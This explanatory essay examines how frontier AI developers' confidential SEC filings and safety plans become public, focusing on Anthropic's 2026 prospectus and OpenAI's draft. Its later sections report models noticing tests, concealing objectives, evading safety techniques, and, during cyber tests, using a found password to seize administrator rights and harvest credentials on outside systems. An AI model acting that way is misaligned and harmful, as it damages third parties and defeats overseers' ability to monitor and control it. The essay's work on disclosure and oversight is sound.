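# Disclosing the confidential planning documents of frontier AI developers

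## What frontier developers plan in private and who can read it

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like other large companies, they write internal planning documents that set out what they intend to build, when and with what resources. Because their own executives describe the technology as dangerous, these documents also set out the safety conditions under which they will build it. Outsiders rarely see these documents and mostly see the stock-market filings, reports to regulators and published safety policies that the companies prepare for others. How much of the plan these texts reveal depends on who they are written for and who can read them in full.

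On 1 June 2026, for example, Anthropic confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, a draft registration statement, an early version of the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In a notice of a few sentences, Anthropic (2026) said the submission "gives us the option to go public" but gave neither a price nor a number of shares. The public first read the filing on 26 October, the date on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share. Trading began the next day, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest initial public offering in history. The SEC's staff therefore had the document for 147 days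 before the public saw any of it, which was 24 days before trading began.

OpenAI took the same route a week later. On 8 June the company said of its confidential draft, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," and added that some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company", according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). By 1 December, OpenAI had delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI has not yet filed publicly, so the SEC holds the draft and the public cannot read it.

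### Plans, filings and public statements

Companies write internal plans, filings and public statements for different readers, so the contents differ. The phrase "what the company has disclosed" can obscure these differences.

Managers write internal plans to make decisions. One that outsiders have seen is OpenAI's "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", dated 2 December 2024. OpenAI wrote it for its own use, but it came out through litigation against another company and is listed among the court exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025). The text is heavily redacted, but Futurism, a technology news site, quoted a passage in which OpenAI said it intended to start "evolving ChatGPT into a super-assistant" in the first half of 2025. The document ties a product to a date, as one would expect of a working plan.

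A company writes a filing for a regulator or for investors because a law requires it. A public statement is for anyone, and the company chooses its subject and timing. Essays by chief executives are public statements. Safety frameworks mostly are too, although some laws now require them. These are published policies in which developers explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A document can also be an internal plan in one version and a public statement in another. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, all full-time employees get the complete version of a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, and the public gets a redacted one.

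A filing is good evidence about a plan. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, the main part of the registration statement, so a company's lawyers have reason to keep it consistent with what the managers intend. A filing can also reveal things that a company might leave out of an essay. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

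But a prospectus exists to tell buyers of shares how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, estimates that risk factors take up about 30% of the filing, and notes that it treats job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe as possible costs to Anthropic. The company even lists its own public statements about AI risk as a hazard, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can issue that warning without saying, as a plan would have to, what it would do at the first sign of such a risk.

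The tone shifts as well. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible. That is one reader's judgement, but Anthropic has a clear incentive to sound normal. No one in government has vouched for the contents either, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

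A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business depends on closing that self-improvement loop. The two positions are compatible, since a company may want a limit on everybody and still prepare to compete until one arrives. But an outsider cannot learn from the essay or the prospectus what Anthropic's research teams will be working on next spring, or how far they mean to take it.

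### Who reads, and what they can do about it

The public, including journalists, academics and rival companies, reads whatever a developer chooses or has to publish. They can compare versions, point out contradictions and press legislators to act, but they cannot ask to see blacked-out passages or control when documents are published. For example, Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published information on the safety tests. It also reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on a model's abilities and test results that usually accompanies a release.

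A regulator can demand documents from a company and can delay or punish it, within the limits of the law it enforces. The SEC could keep Anthropic's shares off the market until the registration was in order, but it was not responsible for judging whether Anthropic's safety measures would work. Laws in several US states and in the EU give other authorities rights to safety documents specifically.

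Outside reviewers, who are independent of the developer, read unpublished material and report on it. They probably see the most of this material but have the least power over decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive its risk reports, which assess the danger its current models pose and how well the safeguards work, with almost nothing removed. They may publish any criticism they like as long as they don't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

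SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems right about METR's formal powers, but it may understate METR's usefulness to others. When METR publishes a disagreement, legislators, regulators and shareholders can act on information they could not have found themselves.

Investors read the prospectus and can decline to buy, sell what they hold, or sue if the company misled them. A shareholder who dislikes Anthropic's safety plan can do little in practice except sell. Each ordinary Class A share carries one vote, but a company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

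Employees see more than many of these readers do. Anthropic has committed to showing its final, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and counts on them to object if the public version leaves out too much. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on people who work for the company that wrote the report.

### Six questions for the documents

The Transformer article collected what specialists wanted companies to share: evidence about what models can do, forecasts of risk together with the measures planned against it, and protection for whistleblowers. Turned into questions that one could put to a planning document, and widened to cover who decides and what happens inside the company, the demands come to six:

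1. What is the developer trying to build, and by when?
2. What share of its computing power and staff goes to safety?
3. What would make it stop or delay?
4. Who can override a safety decision?
5. How does it use its own models internally?
6. What has already gone wrong?

Developers guard the targets and dates central to their internal plans because rivals would like to have them. How developers divide their resources may be even harder to find out. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as its example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Readers of the prospectus can find the total commitments for computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, but that total doesn't show how much goes to safety work. An outside reviewer might learn the split but have to keep it confidential if Anthropic considers it proprietary.

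A useful answer about stopping would name a trigger and who judges whether it has occurred. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy comes close to this for one scenario. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges all of this, and concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

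Under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and what it means for development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake and can elect most of the directors. But if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

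Internal use means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including for AI research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal use, often long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, nobody can learn whether monitoring covers every internal deployment by testing the finished product. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and an outsider has no way to notice if the company should have made one and did not.

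Past failures are the best check on whether these documents describe what people at the company do, but here too the developer mostly controls what is disclosed. Anthropic must promptly notify its board when it substantiates a staff report of a policy breach that involves a material safety risk, but it "may" tell the public. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", and the complaint seems to apply most strongly to incidents.

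### Binding and revocable commitments

Many of the existing answers are safety commitments, which are stated promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety. A commitment is binding if someone outside the company can enforce it, and revocable if the company can withdraw it on its own.

Anthropic has made promises of both sorts. The first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with one without this pledge. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company needed no permission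 from a regulator or court, because the policy was a "voluntary framework", as Anthropic (2026) called it when announcing the change. It issued four further versions by 8 July. By contrast, Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against the public purpose in its charter, and the board cannot remove that duty by posting a new policy.

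A company can scale back an executive's pledge without revising any text. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise.

Non-binding commitments can also be worth reading. The charter duty is so broad that it is hard to say what would breach it. The goals in Anthropic's roadmap, which the company says are "not hard commitments", can be much more exact. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays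 people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October. Anyone can check that date against the target, although Anthropic ran the comparison with the bug bounty itself.

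## How a confidential stock-market filing becomes public

A company has less freedom with a registration statement than with its safety framework, which it can replace whenever it likes, leaving readers to work out what changed. The SEC's staff receive every version of the registration statement. If the offering goes ahead, the public can read those versions too, and later the letters in which the staff questioned them. Until the versions are published, only the staff, the company and its advisers can read them, and the company largely decides how long that lasts.

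### The draft that only the SEC reads

The company first submits a draft registration statement to the SEC for nonpublic review. A filed statement would appear at once on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Submitting a draft lets the company deal with the staff's objections in private until shortly before it launches the offering, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements* explains.

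The law firm Fried Frank (2025) traces this arrangement to the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, which opened it to "emerging growth companies", a category that now covers firms with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Anthropic did not claim that status on the cover of its registration statement. Its revenue was too high to qualify, at about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic could still submit a draft because in 2017 the SEC's staff extended nonpublic review to every company making a first offering. The staff widened the policy again in March 2025, saying in an announcement that this would help companies raise money "without diminishing investor protection" (reproduced in Goodwin, *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations*, 2025).

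Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore submit a draft confidentially only because SEC staff policy allows it, whereas the 2012 law gives small companies that right. Romanek points out in *Corp Fin Issues New Guidance Further Accommodating Nonpublic Draft Registration Statements* that the staff can adjust or end the policy. The law also shields an emerging growth company's draft from freedom-of-information requests, while a larger company has to ask the SEC for confidential treatment.

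The argument for confidential filing is that some companies would otherwise stay private. *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) tested this on the 2012 law. It estimated that, allowing for market conditions, the Act led to 21 additional first offerings a year, a 25% increase. The increase was largest among companies whose disclosures would help competitors most, such as biotechnology firms, and these companies were also more likely to file confidentially. The same may be true of AI developers. But the Act also made other changes, including to the rules on sounding out investors in advance, so the 21 offerings can't all be attributed to confidential filing. The companies were also much smaller than Anthropic, and a developer that needs as much capital as Anthropic does might well have listed anyway.

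A company does not have to announce that it has submitted a draft. If it does, the announcement must comply with legal limits on promoting shares before a public filing. Anthropic's June notice was so short because the company published it under Rule 135, which allows little more than a few basic facts about a planned offering.

### From staff comments to the first sale

The SEC assigns each draft to examiners who know the company's industry. They may review the whole draft, only the accounts, or only a particular issue. They then send comments, in which they can ask the company to revise a passage, add something, or supply extra information to help them understand the draft. The company replies by letter and amends the draft where necessary, and there may be several rounds. It can also ask for a comment to be reconsidered, if necessary by the head of the examiners' division.

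All this comes from the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), which also describes the review's limits. The staff do not judge whether an investment is a good one, and their review is "not a guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate". An examiner might ask Anthropic what evidence it has for a claim about its safeguards, but not whether the safeguards are good enough.

According to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*, a company must publish its registration statement and all earlier nonpublic drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of meetings at which managers pitch the shares to large investors. If there is no roadshow, it must publish them at least 15 days before the statement takes effect. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so its roadshow could start no earlier than 10 November. On that day it filed a second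 amendment with a price range of $70 to $78 a share. By 12 November there were reports of strong orders from the roadshow's first day, which 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, took from the *Financial Times*. After almost five months of private review, the public had close to the legal minimum of time to read the filing before the roadshow began.

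By default, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing. Companies, including Anthropic, prevent this with a standard clause on the cover so that they can keep amending the text. Once SEC staff have no more comments, the company asks the SEC to declare the statement effective, after which it can sell its shares.

The staff's letters and the company's replies come out last. Since January 2012, the staff have released them at least 20 business days after finishing a review, down from at least 45 days before (SEC, 2011). Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November 2026. Excluding Thanksgiving, the 20th business day after that is 17 December, so as of 5 December the letters are not yet due. They may also come out later. Companies can ask the SEC to withhold parts of their replies.

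### What the company has to write and what it can black out

Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain, is based on materiality. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy. A danger to the public is material only if it could also affect the value of the shares. Much of what matters to public safety at a frontier developer also matters to investors, since a catastrophe would presumably hurt the business, but some of it does not. For example, the number of people working on a particular safety problem might matter a great deal to a regulator but hardly at all to a fund manager.

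Within that limit the company must describe its business, its legal disputes and the material factors that make the investment risky. It must also include management's discussion and analysis, in which managers explain the results and any known trends or commitments likely to affect future results. This section is the closest a prospectus comes to a plan. Anthropic's managers, for instance, had to explain an operating loss in the third quarter, and Rijo quotes them attributing it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. An outsider can infer that Anthropic needed more computing power than it had arranged in advance and was willing to pay heavily to get it quickly.

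The company must attach as exhibits its material contracts outside the ordinary course of business, and ordinary contracts if the business substantially depends on them, which could include a deal for chips or data centres. It does not have to attach internal plans, board papers or the full version of a safety roadmap.

Companies can redact terms in these contracts if the terms are not material and the company treats them as private. Until 2019, a company had to apply to the SEC first. Now it redacts the terms itself and marks where it has done so, and SEC staff can ask to see the full text. This applies only to exhibits. To keep information private in the prospectus itself, a company has to leave it out, and the omission is not marked.

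*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that nearly 40% of companies going public redacted something from their registration filings. These companies also sold their shares at a larger discount to the price they then traded at than other companies did. This suggests that investors pay less when information is withheld, and that many companies accept a lower price to keep information from competitors. But the link is a correlation, and companies with secrets may be harder to value for other reasons. The study also predates the 2019 change, which made redaction easier.

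### How the threat of lawsuits shapes the wording

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences. Its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability if they show they investigated with reasonable care.

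Because of that defence, lawyers for the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, normally ask for board minutes, forecasts and major contracts before their clients put their names on a prospectus. Discussions of AI transparency tend to overlook these lawyers, but those working for Anthropic's 22 underwriters may well have seen more of its planning than any AI regulator has. However, they were looking for anything that might lead to a lawsuit, and they keep what they find confidential.

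Companies that fear liability add warnings to a prospectus and remove promises. A sentence such as "we will stop training if the test fails" could be quoted against the company in court if it kept training, so lawyers prefer "we intend to" or "we may". Vague wording is therefore poor evidence that managers have no definite plan. A definite statement is stronger evidence of what they plan, because somebody decided it was true enough to defend.

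Courts have also made it risky to present past events as possibilities. In cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states allowed investors to sue over warnings that something *could* go wrong when, they alleged, it already had. Both cases concerned periodic reports, but the same risk applies to a prospectus.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects a listed company's forecasts if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful cautions, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. The usual justification is that a newcomer has a strong incentive to oversell and no public record against which investors could check its forecasts. Companies can still argue in court that their warnings were clear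 enough to keep a forecast from misleading anyone, but this defense is less certain than the statutory one. Calling a forecast an opinion does not fully protect a company either. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

Lawyers have the most reason to cut dates and targets from the document with the strictest liability, so readers may learn less from it about what a developer intends to build and by when.

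### What a comparison of versions can show

Suppose a June draft contains the words "we will delay deployment" and the October filing has "we may consider delaying deployment" instead. The October wording alone would look like ordinary legal caution. A reader with both versions would see that the company had backed away from a promise, and might learn from the comment letters whether the staff had asked about its basis or the company had dropped it unprompted. But early drafts are tentative, and a change may only reflect something that happened in the meantime.

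Rijo, 梁 and a newsletter writer, Nicholas Zinner, have begun this work on Anthropic's filing, but they compared only the public versions, the earliest of which dates from 26 October. The clearest result concerns a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy, which is met when AI helps to double the pace at which the company's models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows one paragraph through three versions. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models. The public learned of the decision from an amendment to a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's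 news or policy pages.

It is less clear why the text changed. Rijo notes that companies usually file a first amendment either to answer staff comments or to update their accounts, and attributes this one to the accounts. That explains the timing but not the new admission about the past. Anthropic's lawyers may have worried about describing a past event as a possibility, the staff may have asked for the change, or Anthropic may have had new internal estimates. New estimates seem likely to explain the change to the threshold, since Anthropic cited such estimates. The letters due from mid-December are the best chance of finding out why the admission was added.

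The risk factor on models that behave in unintended ways follows the same pattern. According to 梁, Anthropic moved it to first place on 10 November and added real incidents, including one in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights on an outside company's system.

Comparing versions of a filing can reveal a company's resources as well as its risks. Anthropic left the total of its purchase commitments blank in October, put it at $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Nearly all of it was for computing power and infrastructure. Over those eight days, the part that Anthropic could still terminate or that depended on unmet conditions fell from $213.8 billion to $186.2 billion, so more of the plan had become difficult to reverse.

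A mechanical comparison also turns up many trivial edits. After an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", Anthropic replaced "AI" with "SI" in much of the November text but missed some instances. The order did not bind Anthropic. Someone has to separate such edits from the ones that matter.

The June draft is probably the most worth examining. It predates the July version of the scaling policy, which promises to delay development under certain conditions, so a reader could check how Anthropic changed what it told investors about its commitments as the commitments changed. Under the 15-day rule, the draft is no longer secret.

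### What a listed company reports afterwards

Once listed, a US company files an annual report and three quarterly reports each year (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S*). Anthropic's first should be its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. Between these reports, a company must disclose certain events on Form 8-K within four business days, including major contracts, the departure of directors and material cybersecurity incidents. The list does not specifically include changes to a safety framework or dangerous test results, although mine operators have to report safety violations. A developer can report such things voluntarily.

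Investors also have a harder time suing over these later reports. Under the main anti-fraud rule, they must show that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, and the 1995 protection for forecasts now applies. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that investors can sue under that rule over an omission only if it made a statement misleading. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore likely to remain the most legally exposed account of safety work that the company gives investors, even as it goes out of date.

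Regulators may loosen the requirements further. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. This was still a proposal in late November, when accounting scholars criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Anthropic issued four new versions of its scaling policy in under five months this year, all of which could fall between two half-yearly reports. Another proposal from May would exempt newly listed companies from some of the strongest disclosure rules for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026). Corso's *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has also suggested protecting companies from some lawsuits over their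 failure to report how highly publicised events affect them. Those events might include a widely covered AI incident.

### Where OpenAI's draft stands

OpenAI has taken no public step beyond its announcement of 8 June. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that the president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that he expected the company to be ready to list that year. By 1 December the target was the first half of 2027.

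If OpenAI keeps to this, the public will first see the June 2026 draft six months to a year after the SEC received it. By then OpenAI will probably have had to add its 2026 accounts and revise much of the text, so readers would have more versions to compare than with Anthropic's filing. The SEC would release its staff's letters at least 20 business days after the registration took effect.

OpenAI could also decide not to list. A company that abandons its offering can keep its drafts and its correspondence with the SEC private, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*. Whatever OpenAI had told the SEC about its plans and their risks would then stay private unless it leaked or a court ordered its release.

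## What Anthropic's prospectus shows about its safety commitments

The most binding commitments in Anthropic's prospectus are the company's contracts for computing power and the voting rules in its charter. The passages on safety mostly describe risks, beliefs and past incidents, and nearly all of them leave Anthropic free to change its approach without breaking a promise.

### The length and wording of the warnings

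The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). That length proves little by itself, because companies about to list commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Few people expect a quantum computer to threaten humanity, so a company can evidently have a long risk section without describing an existential risk.

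SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted less of its own 2026 prospectus to risk factors than Anthropic did. SpaceX's prospectus had about 38 pages of risk factors in a main body of 277 (14%), while the version of Anthropic's that Reuters had read contained roughly 80 in 261 (31%), according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times (2026) carried, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites, so presumably only some of its 38 pages concerned xAI's models. Page counts can't show which company was more open about its models, though, because a short warning can still be frank.

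The prospectus's warning about AI's risks to humanity is more guarded than the headlines suggest. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the full sentence, in which Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if it lacks appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passive voice matters here because readers learn that somebody at Anthropic is worried, but not who, how many people, or whether the managers agree.

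Anthropic staff had already described the danger in stronger terms in public than the prospectus did. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety researchers, estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI could kill humans within the next decade. An investor who read only the prospectus would have got a milder impression of the danger than one who had followed the chief executive's public remarks. Reuters had seen the unreleased prospectus and published its key phrase four weeks before 26 October. The sentence in the prospectus does not require Anthropic to do anything about the risk, however it develops.

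### What Anthropic admits about its models

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best models. It adds, in a passage Mills quotes, that the models' capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic foresaw this possibility in the first version of its scaling policy, in 2023, and pledged to pause if it happened. It had dropped that pledge by the time it wrote the prospectus. Its narrower promise of July 2026 applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead, so it would not help if several companies' models outpaced their safeguards at the same time.

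Anthropic also has doubts about its tests. Models may notice that they are being tested, which the company calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and they sometimes develop abilities that nobody discovers until after release. Nolan reports that Anthropic also admits its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, "may decline as a result". AI researchers had already warned about this. The problem affects much of what Anthropic publishes, because its risk reports depend on the same kind of testing.

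The prospectus partly explains how Anthropic uses its models internally. The models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of the company's research, including safety research. If a model with a hidden flaw helps build the tests for its successor, the tests may miss the same flaw in the successor. Human reviewers might catch it, but Anthropic warns that the pace of autonomous work alone could exceed their ability to monitor it. The warning does not commit the company to reserving any particular task for humans. Anthropic's use of AI to build AI was already public, and in the weeks before Reuters saw the prospectus, the company had pledged to publish more data on it.

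The prospectus's firmest statements are about past events. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, and also collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. That is reassuring about the models' aims but less so about the company's control, since a test should not reach another organisation's systems whatever the model is trying to do.

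Mills described these incidents on the day of the first public filing, so they were already public when Anthropic made them more prominent by putting them in its leading risk factor on 10 November. Some of the story may have been public even before October, because ABC News's report on the filing linked to another ABC story in which Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests.

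ABC News also quotes Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had disclosed much the same about weapons in September. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for such help, which covers existing weapons.

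In a passage on insurance, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In that case, the incident could hurt shareholders as well as the public. Victims could recover little more than Anthropic itself was able to pay, and shareholders would receive only what remained after all other claims were paid.

### The contracts behind the plan

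Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing a plan to have AI speed up AI research, and on 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold. Neither the plan nor the statement obliges the company to continue. It could slow the work, and Amodei called in a September essay for the industry to pace itself. Anthropic's contracts for computing power constrain it more than either the plan or the statement does.

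Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, according to Mills, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements.

Anthropic had announced several of these partnerships before, but the exhibits added the terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover rent on chips, with interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash as it falls due. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. These contracts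 specify an amount and a trigger, and another party has a reason to enforce them. The safety passages that journalists and analysts have highlighted from the filing have none of these features.

The contracts leave Anthropic some flexibility. Anthropic estimates, according to Zinner, that it will keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale. That would cover well over a year of the payments, before counting any revenue.

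The filing has much less on what Anthropic spends on safety. The Straits Times reports that the prospectus Reuters saw calls safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, without giving an amount. Earlier in September, Anthropic said publicly that safety took up roughly 6% of its research computing power in one sample week in July. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only that week, but it shows more about how the company divides its resources than the draft prospectus did, and no securities rule required Anthropic to disclose it.

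### Who can override whom

Anthropic's charter also binds the company and is harder to change than its scaling policy. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of shares, which make its voting rules complicated.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
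| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so in practice the founders choose them. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". The founders' share of control lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, but the trust's share of control has no expiry date.

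The trust's trustees choose most of the board, but under the prospectus they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees also appoint their own successors. Before doing so, they must notify a board committee whose members include Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, according to Zinner and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October.

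Much of this structure was public before the filing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a trust that would elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. The Information reported the founders' plan for voting control in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

It was less clear how anyone could override the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a "kill switch". The blogger loops (2026) found no such mechanism in the charter of the time and concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together. If so, the employees' limited votes are important,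 because the founders could not overrule it alone.

### A hypothetical vote on dropping a safety policy

It is unclear whether Anthropic's executives would need anyone's approval to withdraw the July 2026 promise to delay development under certain conditions. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

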